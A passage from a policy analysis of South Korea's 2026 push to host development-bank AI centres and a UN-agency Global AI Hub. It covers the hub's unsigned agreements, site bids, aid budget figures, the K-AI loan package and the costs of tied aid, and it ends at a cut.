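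Video calls at odd hours can deal with some of this, but they are a poor way to find out why a tool fails. Nobody knew that the lighting in clinics would make the eye-screening tool fail until nurses used it there. Any centre in South Korea will need people in the borrowing countries to watch such trials, and sending staff abroad leaves fewer to share an office with the other banks.

The people who design loans also work elsewhere, mostly at a bank's headquarters or in the borrower's capital. The new South Korean grants total $20 million, about 0.05 per cent of the $38 billion in yearly financing that the Inter-American bank expects to reach by 2030. Such small grants can influence large loans only if the officials in charge of the loans want them to, and an official who finds the AI centre slow or unhelpful can ignore it.

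Putting the centres together could also create extra work, because each bank answers to its own shareholders and has its own rules on spending, data and hiring. A bank acting alone may be quicker if every joint project needs approval from several headquarters and the finance ministry in Seoul.

### Pilots that stay small

Development banks already finance a good deal of AI, but Kunal Walia's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026) calls their investment "wide but thin". Its examples of pilots include a tool for Armenia's tax office, experiments with municipalities in Chile, and a competition for ideas on road safety in Asia. Elsewhere the banks pay for data centres, broadband and digital identity schemes. Walia argues that they invest in components rather than whole systems, so a country can end up with a cable, an identity card and a promising trial, but no service that uses all three.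 The World Bank, the Inter-American bank's innovation arm and the Asian bank backed the three pilots, so half of the six banks bound for South Korea are among those he criticises.

Shared offices could help with part of this. If the Chilean experiments worked, Inter-American bank staff could explain them in person to colleagues planning something similar for Viet Nam. The banks could also agree on one way to test a tool, so that a company would not have to repeat the process for each of the six. For this to work, they would also have to tell each other about their failures, which banks don't like to do in front of a donor.

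But pilots often stay small for reasons unrelated to where the bank's staff work. One is that the government has to pay the running costs, as with the medicine labels. An AI system that advised 5,000 farmers in a trial would cost $2 million a year to run for two million farmers at one dollar each, and the finance ministry may prefer to spend that money on fertiliser.

Slow purchasing is a second obstacle. A ministry might write its requirements in January 2027, get its loan a year later, and need nine more months to choose a supplier. The supplier would then start work in late 2028 on a system designed for the AI of early 2027. AI prices have also fallen so fast that a contract with a fixed price for each query could leave the ministry paying far too much. A better contract would state the result the ministry wants, such as correct answers in the local language, and let the supplier change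 models as they improve. Experts from the six banks could write a standard contract of this kind, but the banks' headquarters would still have to adopt it, and the borrower's purchasing laws would have to allow it.

South Korea can probably influence this more through its money than through its choice of building. The finance ministry could make it a condition of its trust funds that no pilot receives a grant until the borrowing government has estimated the yearly cost of a national service and named the budget that would pay for it. It could also reserve part of each fund for the second year after a successful pilot, when the grant has usually run out and the loan has not yet arrived.

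## The UN agencies' planned AI hub

The South Korean government wants the UN-agency hub to work out what AI tools places such as refugee camps and rural clinics need, and then build them. Development banks can pay for such tools, but somebody else usually has to design and build them. Nine international organisations have said they will take part in the hub. As of 5 December 2026, however, it has no site or published budget, and no agency is known to be required to send staff. Some South Korean officials have nevertheless talked since May as if their country had already won the hub in a contest with six other countries.

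### From Gyeongju to Geneva

The plan goes back to 2024, when Lee Jae-myung still led the opposition. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), Lee told Cha Ji-ho, a member of parliament, to draw up an AI strategy. Cha had worked for Doctors Without Borders and taught at the University of Manchester, and he knew senior people at the UN. He and Kim Woochang, a KAIST professor who is now the president's secretary for AI policy, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies.

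The government first won agreement for a regional center. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, held its leaders' summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, in autumn 2025. The leaders' joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI Center in South Korea. It would be the country's first international AI body. Some members objected, and an APEC official credited the eventual agreement to all-night work by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of South Korea's National Security Office.

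The status of that centre is unclear. The government has a programme that grew out of the summit, with 10.5 billion won for 2026, but 박 of the Electronic Times describes it as an effort to create special districts for AI companies, separate from the Global AI Hub. On 7 September the science ministry began taking applications from seven regions, with an average of 2.3 billion won each over two years. The suggested trials include on-demand self-driving buses and data-sharing between factories. *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry gives priority to groups in which a South Korean AI company leads and a foreign one takes part. The programme may be good industrial policy, but it is far from an international centre that APEC's members would recognise as partly theirs.

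After Gyeongju, Kim Woochang proposed bringing the AI work of all international organisations to South Korea. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok convened a task force for this on 10 March 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026), the task force was to lead the creation of a platform for coordinating AI across UN agencies and secure the platform's headquarters for South Korea.

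A week later, in Geneva, Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies, covering health (WHO), food aid (World Food Programme, WFP), development (UNDP), telecommunications (ITU), labour (International Labour Organization, ILO) and migration (International Organization for Migration, IOM). Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) notes that the letter is not binding. The letter records that each agency is willing to talk further, and leaves governance, structure and funding to later negotiations.

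On 21 May the UN Environment Programme, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the children's agency, UNICEF, joined the original six at a ceremony in Seoul. All nine issued a joint statement with the government, and five development banks also took part. The heads of the ILO, IOM, ITU and UNDP attended, while UNHCR and UNICEF sent deputies. Herald Business has since reported that all nine organisations signed letters of intent. Accounts from the spring put the number at six, so the other three may have signed only the joint statement.

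Since then the government has mostly worked on where to put the hub. On 7 October Ryu told ambassadors from 22 countries that South Korea would establish it, and ZDNet Korea reported that officials were still trying to set up an office. On 19 October Science Minister Bae said the hub would launch soon. In May officials had been aiming for 2027. The ministry has yet to choose a city, so Bae can hardly have meant a finished campus, though the government could open a small temporary office at any time.

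### What the hub would do

According to Digital Today, the May statement sets out three roles for the hub. It would promote the use of AI in developing countries through policy advice, technical standards and guidelines. It would help agencies and countries share data, models and examples of what has worked. It would also develop tools and test them on real problems.

Officials told Asia Business Daily that the agencies would first build a joint platform with specialist staff, and that each would then apply AI to its own projects. There is a good case for starting with the platform, because the agencies could split the cost of tools they all need. A speech-recognition model for Somali would be useful to WHO nurses, WFP warehouse workers and UNHCR registration staff, but each agency would find it hard to justify the whole cost alone. If adapting and testing the model cost $900,000, an equal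 split would reduce that to $300,000 each.

The officials also claimed that the agencies had no AI experts of their own before South Korea stepped in, which is an exaggeration. The ITU runs AI for Good, a Geneva-based programme that links dozens of UN bodies, and the WFP has its own AI strategy. But the agencies seem short of money and coordination after the United States suspended funding, so a country that offers a plan and money can get a hearing quickly.

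Sharing data is harder than sharing a model. In a drought in the Horn of Africa, for example, IOM tracks where people are moving, the WFP follows food prices, and UNHCR knows how full the camps are. A forecast that combined all three might show where people will need food in six weeks. But the combined records could also help a hostile government find people who had fled from it. The agencies could reduce this risk by pooling district totals rather than names, though small groups can be recognisable even in totals. Someone at the hub would need the authority to refuse a useful project if its data were too dangerous to combine, and South Korea's government has not announced who would have it.

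Like the development banks' centres, the hub would need people abroad to watch its trials. The agencies are better placed than the banks to do this because UNHCR and the WFP already have staff in camps and warehouses who could report within days that a tool was failing.

The agencies have publicly welcomed the idea. ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) quotes its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as saying that "initiatives like this are essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". According to the prime minister's office, the heads of the ILO, IOM and WHO expressed support in Geneva in March and agreed to stay in close touch about the details. In May, the four agency heads said they would cooperate using all their organisations' capabilities. None of these reported remarks commits an agency to a number of staff or a sum of money.

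### Staff and money

The hub is supposed to be an international campus where agency employees work full-time alongside people from governments, development banks, universities and companies. In late May the government was negotiating with the UN over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be South Korean.

The share of South Koreans on the hub's staff would affect its independence and expertise, as well as jobs. UN employees are barred from taking instructions from any government, but an official on loan from a ministry in Seoul will usually return to it. If seconded South Koreans made up most of the staff, other countries could reasonably see the hub as a branch of the South Korean government. Having very few of them, however, would make it harder for the hub to draw on the country's engineers, who are a large part of what South Korea has to offer.

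The only sum published specifically for the hub is the 500 million won (roughly $350,000) that 박 reported in June, which comes from a supplementary budget and is meant to pay for choosing the site. The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency are running the site selection.

For 2027, the science ministry put the hub under a 1.17 trillion won budget heading called "AI inclusive society". 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists other items under the same heading, including more AI-centred universities and new graduate schools, but gives no separate figure for the hub. The heading makes up about an eighth of the ministry's AI request of 9.42 trillion won. After the National Assembly's plenary session of 2 December, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, still put the AI total at 9.4 trillion won, so parliament seems to have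 left the overall amount roughly unchanged, though the hub's funding could still have changed within it.

If each of the nine organisations sent ten people, and each person cost $200,000 a year in salary, housing and schooling, the staff would cost roughly $18 million a year. At 1,400 won to the dollar, that is about 25 billion won, or 2 per cent of the budget heading, which South Korea could easily afford. Computing, field trials and a building could cost several times as much, and the agencies will want to know who will pay for them in later years as well as the first.

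### How it would connect with the banks

In May, Koo Yun-cheol proposed a link under which the UN agencies would handle most of the early steps, from identifying a need to testing a tool, and a development bank would finance the tool's wider use.

For example, UNICEF might learn that health workers in three countries struggle to decide which malnourished children need hospital care. Engineers at the hub could adapt an open-weight model to the local languages, and UNICEF could test it in 40 clinics. If more of the children who needed hospital care received it, a development bank could include the tool in its next health loan, and the government could expand its use to 4,000 clinics.

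The last step is complicated because development banks generally require open competition for large contracts, so a health ministry could not simply award the contract to the company that built the tool at the hub. The hub could publish the model and the test results so that any qualified company could bid to install and maintain the tool. This would also let the ministry switch suppliers if the first did badly. The company that built the tool might object, however, unless the hub had paid it properly for that work.

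The two hubs also answer to different ministries, the UN agencies' hub to the science ministry and the banks' hub to the finance ministry. The government and its partners planned to have working groups write a phased implementation plan. Until they publish it, the link between the hubs is mainly something two ministers have said they intend.

Distance could weaken it further. The World Bank's centre is already in Songdo, so if the science ministry puts the UN agencies in Daejeon, a science city in the middle of the country, the two will be about 150 kilometres apart. Staff could still cooperate, but they would lose the chance meetings that were one of the arguments for putting everyone in South Korea.

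### Did South Korea win a contest?

Officials in the presidential office, the government and the ruling party told Asia Business Daily that seven countries had competed for the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. They said the others offered far larger contributions and many UN employees preferred to live in the West, but South Korea won because it had a ready plan, treated AI as a basic social good, and had strong technology without depending on the United States or China for the safe sharing of data. A senior UN official reportedly told Cha's team that he had never seen the UN unite and sign an agreement so fast.

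All of this comes from officials who deserve the credit if it is true. The report gives no figures for the rival offers and no comment from any of the six other governments, and the ITU's page on the May ceremony mentions no competition. It is also unclear what the rivals were bidding for, since the same officials say the UN had no plan for AI until the South Koreans brought one, and MLex describes the platform as something South Korea was setting out to initiate. Persuading others to join its own project would not amount to beating six bidders for an existing one. The other governments may have offered to host various kinds of AI work, and South Korean officials may then have counted those offers as bids for the same thing.

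Switzerland, which supposedly stood to lose from the hub, behaved more like a prospective partner. On 18 March, the day after the signing in Geneva, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, asked for a phone call with Kim Min-seok. They spoke for 20 minutes, and Parmelin said he wanted to keep discussing the hub. Switzerland may have been worried about losing UN work, hoping for a share in the new project, or both.

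South Korea has won a contest to host an international body. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, asked for candidates to host its headquarters, and in October 2012 its board chose Songdo over five others, including Bonn and Geneva. The UN agencies' hub has had no comparable process, with no single institution, known list of candidates or recorded decision.

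Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) argued on 28 March that South Korea had "not yet secured a UN AI institution". In the outlet's view, the country had gained leverage, because interest from six agencies made it worth preparing a serious offer. Three more agencies and five banks have since joined, which makes the argument slightly out of date but doesn't overturn it. On 7 July, six weeks after officials had celebrated getting the hub, 전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), an opinion column in the Electronic Times, still described South Korea as working to attract it.

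The officials' claim of neutrality is weaker than their claim to have had a good plan. Breeze in Busan points out that South Korea is an American treaty ally whose economy is deeply tied to the semiconductor contest between the United States and China. It says the government should instead argue that South Korea can host international work without turning that work into a tool of one power. The agencies could check that claim by asking whose chips and cloud services the hub would use, where it would keep its records, and whether Chinese, Indian and American researchers would get access on the same terms. If the hub stored refugee records with an American cloud company, for example, American courts might be able to order the company to produce them, wherever the servers were.

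South Korea very quickly persuaded nine organisations to work with it on a hub, apparently before any similar plan existed. Nothing published so far would stop any of them from signing a similar letter with Japan or the United Arab Emirates next year.

### What is still unsigned

| Step | Date | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent with six agencies | 17 March 2026 | Willingness to negotiate; not binding |
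| Joint statement with nine organisations | 21 May 2026 | Shared aims and three roles |
| Phased implementation plan | None published | Should turn the roles into projects |
| Choice of city | Around February 2027, by Incheon's estimate | Location only |
| Host-country agreement | None announced | Legal status, immunities, staff and money |

The last step, the host-country agreement, matters most. It is a treaty or similar contract that lets an international body operate without depending on the goodwill of whoever is in government. It has to establish whether the hub can hire people, sign a lease and buy servers in its own name. It should protect the hub's premises and records, so that the police cannot enter or seize files without permission. It also covers visas, taxes, jobs for spouses, and how much the host will pay and for how long.

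The hub's records need protection for the sake of the people they describe. A migrant who gives IOM her fingerprints needs to know that neither a South Korean court nor a later government with different views on migration can demand them. South Korea already gives UN agencies some legal protection under general conventions. Whether that protection would cover a database shared with companies and universities depends on the hub's legal form.

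The government could create a new organisation with its own director and budget, which would be the clearest arrangement but the slowest to set up. Nine agencies could instead each open an office in the same building under their own rules, which would be faster but might leave nobody in charge of shared data. Or one agency, perhaps the ITU or UNDP, could run the hub for the rest. ZDNet Korea describes the hub as going beyond the form of a single international organisation. That seems to make a new organisation less likely, but it doesn't show which of the other options the government prefers.

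The Green Climate Fund signed its headquarters agreement with South Korea in June 2013, about eight months after its board chose Songdo. If the hub's agreement took as long, counting from February 2027, it would be signed in October 2027. It will probably take longer, because the hub involves nine organisations and the fund only needed to satisfy one board. South Korea's constitution also requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties that put a heavy financial burden on the state, so an expensive agreement could take longer than a cheap one.

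Breeze in Busan suggests that the hub may be more modest than a headquarters, such as a training centre or a project office. This might suit developing countries just as well. Officials from Ghana, for example, would gain more from a small team that tested three useful tools a year than from a large campus that spent its first three years recruiting.

### Incheon and its rivals

The science ministry will choose the site through an open competition. Incheon's city government forecasts a call for bids in December, proposals in January, and a decision around February 2027 (김, 2026, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*).

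Incheon has the advantage of already hosting 15 international organisations, as well as the World Bank centre, in its Songdo district. New staff would have neighbours with the same visa and school problems, and local officials have dealt with those problems for more than ten years. The country's main airport is also in the city, which would help staff who spend much of their time in Africa or South Asia.

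On 30 November about 100 people, including the mayor, members of parliament and representatives of international organisations, adopted a joint declaration supporting the bid. The city has put a vice mayor in charge of a special team, and on 16 December it plans to launch a council of companies, universities and public bodies with four working groups. One is to arrange trials at the airport, the seaport and other logistics sites, and another would help tested products reach local companies and markets abroad.

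The trials are the less convincing part of Incheon's case. The WFP may learn very little about getting grain down a flooded road in South Sudan from software that speeds up cargo at one of the world's best airports. A port could still be a good place to test whether a system reads labels or predicts delays correctly before anyone uses it where conditions are harder.

Daejeon is offering research instead. On 16 November its mayor signed an agreement with 36 institutions, including KAIST and national institutes for electronics, energy and measurement standards. Herald Business reports that he presented the city as a hub for verifying AI solutions. That fits one of the UN hub's main jobs well, since an agency needs measurement experts to check whether a diagnostic tool is accurate. But Daejeon has fewer international organisations and is farther from the airport.

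By July, other places had also shown interest, including the combined region of South Jeolla and Gwangju in the south-west, and Uiwang, Gwacheon and Osan near Seoul. Breeze in Busan considers Songdo the strongest general candidate but thinks Busan could handle work on shipping, ports and disasters. It warns against treating the hub as a prize that one region deserves and suggests asking which functions belong where.

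This advice is sensible, but the government may find it hard to follow. President Lee wants AI to bring growth to every region, and Incheon is in the crowded capital area. Sending the hub elsewhere would help keep that promise, but the agencies' staff have to want to live there. Splitting it between two cities could please more voters, but a small organisation would then have to run two sets of offices. The ministry could reduce the political pressure by publishing, before the bids arrive, how many points it gives for schools, transport, research and cost. Asking the nine organisations what they want would also help.

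### Safety, standards and the UN dialogue

The hub's published mandate addresses AI safety mostly through its first part, technical standards and guidelines for developing countries. ZDNet Korea also reports an ambition to lead global AI norms and standards. The three published roles do not include testing the most powerful models before release, investigating accidents, or setting limits on what AI agents may do.

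The hub would also have little power to impose rules. The ITU publishes technical standards that are generally voluntary for governments and companies, and the WHO issues guidance to health ministries. None of the nine organisations can stop a company from releasing a model. A standard from the hub would be binding only if governments wrote it into law or contracts, or if the development banks made it a condition of their loans.

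Within those limits, the hub could still do valuable work by requiring developers to report a tool's results separately for each language, and by having its staff check them. A health chatbot might recognise 95 out of 100 emergencies when patients describe them in English, but only 70 in Hausa. Without separate results, a ministry in northern Nigeria that has no testing laboratory might discover this only after people had died. If the banks refused to finance tools without such results, companies would have a strong reason to produce them. This is the most promising use of the link between the two hubs, and it would cost far less than building new tools.

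South Korea's commercial hopes create a conflict of interest. Cha Ji-ho told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for South Korean AI companies. A standard can favour a company without naming it, for instance by requiring a data format that only a few firms already use. The agencies could guard against this by letting outsiders comment on drafts and barring companies from voting on rules for their own products.

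South Korea has a separate role in the UN's wider talks on AI. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly named Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, as a co-chair of the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He is not the member of parliament with a similar name. The other co-chair is Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of the Caribbean country Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to the Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), the meeting will be on 3 and 4 May 2027.

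The General Assembly set up the AI governance dialogue in August 2025 so that governments could discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York. EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reports that the UN expects the annual report of its scientific panel on AI to inform the discussion. The resolution that created the dialogue also deals with gaps in countries' AI capabilities and encourages voluntary help so that developing countries can attend.

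The co-chairs lead the preparations, so they have some influence over what governments discuss and who takes part. They cannot make the governments agree, and the dialogue has no authority over the hub. Cha Ji-hoon could use the months before May to give unequal access to AI a prominent place on the agenda, which would suit both South Korea and many poorer countries. He would have to be more careful about promoting the hub, since China, the United States and other governments with their own offers will expect a co-chair to treat them equally.

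## What South Korea spends and what its companies stand to gain

South Korea's aid budget for 2026 is about 5.4 trillion won, less than it budgeted a year earlier. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of national income, well below the average for rich donor countries. The country's main AI offer to developing countries, the K-AI package, works mostly through loans. Officials say they expect the package to win business for South Korean companies.

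### An aid budget below its 2025 level

On 23 July 2026 a government committee under Prime Minister Han Seong-sook requested 6.31 trillion won for foreign aid in 2027, according to 곽 (2026), in *한성숙 "AI로 개발협력 혁신"…내년 ODA 6.3조 요구*. The Korea Times' *Korea proposes 2027 ODA budget at $4.6 billion* (2026) reports that the request still had to go through a budget review and parliament. It was 871 billion won, or 16 per cent, above the 2026 budget. Even if approved in full, it would leave aid below the 2025 level of about 6.5 trillion won, because the government cut more than a trillion won in 2026.

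| | Aid (trillion won) | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget | 6.5 | 0.24% |
| 2026 budget | 5.4 | 0.20% |
| 2027 request | 6.3 | 0.23% |
| If South Korea matched the OECD donors' average for 2024 | 8.9 | 0.33% |
| If South Korea met the UN target | 18.9 | 0.7% |

The shares assume a national income of 2,700 trillion won, roughly the 2025 level. Income is rising with the chip boom, so the true shares for 2026 and 2027 are probably a little lower. South Korea gave 0.21 per cent of its national income in aid in 2024 by the OECD's official measure, which counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. Matching that year's donor average would take about 3.5 trillion won more than the 2026 aid budget. The United States and several European governments have since cut aid deeply, so South Korea could move closer to the average without giving any more.

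South Korea could afford to give more. 김 (2026) reports in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* that taxes from the chip boom allowed the government to propose total spending of 820.9 trillion won for 2027, a record increase of 12.8 per cent, and a new investment fund of 162 trillion won. Aid would make up 0.77 per cent of that spending if the full request is approved, compared with 0.75 per cent in 2026. The science ministry's AI budget, at 9.4 trillion won, is 1.5 times the whole aid request.

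The request probably shrank before it reached parliament. *외교부 ODA(공적개발원조) 예산 2년 연속 감소* (유, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's aid budget falls for a second year in the September proposal, although the ministry's total budget grows by 2.4 per cent. The government's fund for development loans also loses 110 billion won. Other aid spending, such as payments to development banks, would therefore have to grow by more than 980 billion won for the total to reach the July figure.

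The record on climate aid is another reason for caution. At the UN climate summit in Baku in 2024, the then environment minister said South Korea would increase its contributions, including "green" aid. President Lee's government inherited that promise, but the ministry's green aid budget fell by 40 per cent, from 47.1 billion won in 2025 to 28.2 billion in 2026 (김, 2026, *‘녹색나눔’ 늘린다더니… 韓, ‘그린 ODA’ 예산 40% 깎았다*). Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il's pledge on AI included no sum, so it would be hard to show that a later cut had broken it.

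### How much of the aid is for AI

The committee approved the government's first strategy for AI in aid at the same July meeting. 곽 gives no total for AI, but the loan fund's budget gives a rough idea of how much new money could be involved. According to 임 (2026), in *몸집 키운 유상 ODA, 집행은 못 따라갔다…EDCF 5570억 구조조정*, the finance ministry took 557 billion won from existing loan projects for 2027 and moved about 447 billion of it elsewhere within the fund. An official said the aim was to expand priority fields such as AI and digital technology, though some of the money went to other projects.

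If all 447 billion won went to AI, it would be 24 per cent of the loan fund's 2027 budget, 7 per cent of all the aid requested, and about five US cents for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. New AI lending is presumably lower, although AI projects already under way would add to the total.

Most of the cuts were to roads, bridges and railways. Funding for a ring road in the Philippines, for example, fell from 269 billion won in 2026 to 60 billion in 2027. The ministry attributed at least 325 billion won of the cuts to slow progress, so some borrowers may receive their money later. But it chose to cut another 183 billion won from projects it now gives lower priority.

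One of the slow projects was an IT park in Karachi, Pakistan, whose 2027 budget fell by more than 60 per cent. Digital projects can be delayed as easily as road projects, and delays do them more damage because their equipment goes out of date faster.

The fund also plans to lend less overall. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Approve 9 Trillion Won in EDCF by 2028* reports that the plan for three years of new loans is more than 5 trillion won smaller than the previous one, a cut of over a third. The plan treats AI and Korean culture as the new sources of growth, so AI is gaining a larger share of the reduced lending.

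### What the K-AI package contains

The finance ministry launched the package in July 2026. According to 오 (2026), in *정부, 개도국에 'AI 통째 수출'…유상 ODA에 K-AI 패키지 얹는다*, it first combined AI software with data centres and paid for both with concessional loans, which governments repay over a long period at well below market interest rates. In September the government offered African countries a version that also included power infrastructure, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, 아프리카에 'K-AI 패키지' 제안…AI·인프라 통합 지원*. Channel Africa's *Korea unveils AI package to accelerate Africa’s transformation* also lists internet connections and AI for farming, health care, energy and transport.

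Bundling makes sense because a hospital can't use a diagnostic system without electricity and an internet connection. It also addresses Kunal Walia's complaint that development banks finance components rather than whole systems. But a bundle makes prices harder to compare. A ministry can easily find out what other companies charge for servers, but not what a combined data centre, power supply and farming service should cost.

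The Export-Import Bank manages the loan fund for the finance ministry. 권 reports in the Seoul Shinmun that the government will link the package to its Knowledge Sharing Program, which sends South Korean advisers to foreign governments, and will help with follow-up projects and investment. KOICA's grants appear to run separately. In *From vocational training to AI governance*, Park (2026) counts 11 KOICA projects on AI and digital government in Central Asia under way or about to start.

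The package does not seem to have its own application process, so a country would presumably use the loan fund's normal one. The borrowing government sends a request and a feasibility study through the South Korean embassy. The finance ministry consults other ministries, and the Export-Import Bank appraises the project. If the project passes, the two governments sign an agreement, the bank signs the loan contract, and the borrower chooses suppliers. The 2027 aid plan expands "proposal-type" aid, in which South Korea apparently suggests projects to suit a partner's needs. This would help governments that lack the staff to write a feasibility study, but would give South Korea more say over what they ask for.

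Two projects had been named by September. The larger is an institute in Tanzania that will train specialists in AI, robotics and data analysis. According to *South Korea Lends Tanzania $170m for AI Institute* (Whitehead, 2026), South Korea approved a $170 million loan for the institute, which is the loan fund's first AI project. News of the approval came five weeks after the launch, so officials had probably been preparing the institute before the package existed. The other project is a voucher programme that gives African start-ups access to cloud computing.

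The Tanzanian loan is large by the standards of South Korean grants. KOICA spent about $440 million on the five Central Asian countries combined between 1992 and 2025, an average of $13 million a year. But Tanzania has to repay the loan. If it repaid in equal instalments over 25 years, it would pay $6.8 million a year plus interest, on top of the cost of teachers, electricity and new equipment.

### Business for South Korean companies

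According to 오's report, the package is meant to support growth in developing countries and help South Korean firms expand abroad. The report's headline describes this as exporting AI "whole". Etoday, which published 곽's article, quoted then finance minister Koo Yun-cheol as saying that AI aid would create future demand and help domestic technology enter foreign markets.

Park Yun-kyu, who heads the state IT agency NIPA, was franker still in November, when he called for a "K-AI Silk Road" that would use development banks and global funds to bring South Korean companies large trials and orders, according to 최 (2026), in *박윤규 원장 "K-AI 실크로드 개척할 때⋯해외서 한국 AI 관심 늘어"*. Park said South Korea was the most trustworthy partner for emerging countries that worry about depending on Big Tech. He also wanted their AI projects to become a "blue ocean", a market with little competition, for South Korean firms.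 But a country trying to avoid dependence needs several competing suppliers.

Park's agency, NIPA, is also a partner in the Songdo centre's advisory work. That gives it a conflict of interest, because it could help a ministry write its requirements while promoting companies that want the contract. The World Bank could reduce the problem by keeping NIPA's advisers off any project on which a company they support plans to bid.

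Cha Ji-ho hopes that the standards of the UN agencies' planned hub will create opportunities for South Korean AI companies. The July aid strategy treats the hub as a base for working with those companies as well as with international organisations.

Kim Dong-hwan went further in a column that month, 전자신문's *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), arguing that the hub could end up as a diplomatic symbol if it had no connection to domestic industry. He wanted formal arrangements for South Korean firms and research institutes to carry out the hub's projects, trials and procurement, and a separate route for the firms into international public markets. Kim runs the AI company 42Maru, so he has an interest in this.

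How objectionable this is depends on what a "separate route" means. Many governments teach their companies how to bid for development contracts. South Korea and the World Bank planned two procurement briefings for South Korean firms in 2024, under the previous president, according to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Sang-mok "World Bank Should Support Adoption of Digital New Technologies"*. At the Africa conference in September 2026, the government arranged one-to-one meetings for 22 companies. These efforts should help the buyer by adding bidders. Reserving contracts for South Korean firms would exclude other bidders and conflict with the development banks' usual rules on open competition.

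Companies want similar help at home. After parliament's session on the 2027 budget, firms and academics said the state should create early demand for domestic AI as well as pay to develop it, according to 김 in ZDNet Korea. A foreign health ministry can meet the same need as a South Korean one by becoming a young company's first large customer and giving it a result to show to the next customer.

Some people want AI in the aid budget for reasons other than exports. *데이터 센터, 독파모 그리고 ODA* (김, 2026), a September column in the Electronic Times, opens with a glacier collapse in Nepal that left more than 1,000 people dead or missing. It argues that a model tracking the ice and river levels every day could have given people several more hours to escape. Such a warning would benefit Nepal even if no South Korean company made money from it.

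### What tied aid costs

Aid is tied when the recipient has to spend it on goods or services from the donor country. In the early 2020s South Korea tied somewhere between a third and a half of its bilateral aid, depending on the year and the counting method. OECD donors tied about a fifth or less on average. The difference comes largely from loans. South Korea's loan fund has traditionally limited its main contracts to South Korean companies, although it also makes untied loans.

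The best-known estimate of the cost of tying aid comes from the economist Catrinus Jepma, whose 1991 review of the research for the OECD found that tying usually raised the price of goods and services by 15 to 30 per cent. The studies behind that figure are old and deal mostly with ordinary goods and construction. Tying could raise the price of AI by less, because a South Korean company can adapt an existing model at little cost, or by more, because officials find it hard to judge what the software is worth.

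Even a modest markup can cancel much of the benefit of a cheap loan. A $100 million loan whose repayments are worth only $50 million in today's money is equivalent to a $50 million gift. If the borrower has to buy from suppliers who charge 20 per cent more than their competitors, it gets equipment that would have cost $83 million elsewhere. That reduces the value of the gift by a third, to $33 million, yet the donor can still report the loan on the same terms.

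Donors that choose what to finance partly by what their companies sell also tend to favour large projects with a lot of imported equipment over salaries, repairs and local services. Jepma's review and later evaluations both describe this pattern. An OECD-backed study in 2009 found that donor-country firms often kept winning much of the work even after donors formally untied their aid, partly because the firms heard about projects earlier and knew the donor's rules.

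OECD donors have agreed that the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Tanzania, can use most of the aid they receive to buy from suppliers in any country. The agreement is a non-binding recommendation, so the Tanzanian institute's freedom to buy equipment from any country would be a good test of how South Korea intends to use the package. Whitehead does not give the loan's purchasing terms.

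Even an untied loan can favour one country's companies through the project's design. 오 describes the package as building South Korean AI technology and components into the recipient's infrastructure. If the design requires a particular South Korean AI chip, an Indian company can still bid, but it will have to buy the chip from a rival.

### How companies' interests could help or harm

Ould Tah of the African Development Bank gave the recipients' side at the September conference, where Koo presented the package. "Africa must not simply consume imported technologies," he said, adding that it had to be able to build, govern and adapt its own. Equatorial Guinea's deputy finance minister, Milagrosa Obono Angüe, complained that 80 per cent of Africa's data was stored abroad, at great expense. A South Korean-financed data centre could move some of that data back to Africa, but a foreign company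 could still control it if only that company knew how to run the centre.

There is still a good case for letting companies profit. Few voters in the donor country support aid, as the cut in green aid suggests, but companies that expect orders will probably defend AI lending when the next cuts come. Suppliers that want to build a reputation also have a reason to make their systems work. South Korean companies can offer systems they already run, such as the medicine tracking in Mozambique, whereas a university or aid agency might have to build them from scratch.

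But this argument works best for projects that companies want to sell. A data centre brings in far more revenue than a text-message tutor such as Rori in Ghana. At Rori's cost of about $5 per pupil, $170 million would pay for about 34 million pupils, more than all the schoolchildren in Tanzania. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tanzania also needs engineers and pupils need access to a phone to use the tutor. Still, a lender should be able to explain why the institute is a better use of that much debt, beyond the fact that the lender's own companies can build it.

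The trend towards bigger projects may make this worse. The 2027 plan cuts the number of aid projects from 1,763 to 1,227 but raises the proposed budget, so the average project grows from about 3.1 billion won to 5.1 billion. Fewer projects are easier to supervise, and the government has good reason to drop those that perform badly. But large contracts suit large suppliers, and small trials of cheap tools may become harder to fund.

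Dependence is the other danger, and it usually appears after the loan has been spent. A start-up that builds its product on free South Korean cloud computing may find it expensive to move when the voucher runs out. A ministry may discover that only the original supplier can update its software. Relying on a South Korean company may be safer than relying on an American or Chinese one, because South Korea is less able to use that dependence for political pressure. But the ministry still has little bargaining power when the supplier raises its prices.

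### The contract terms that matter

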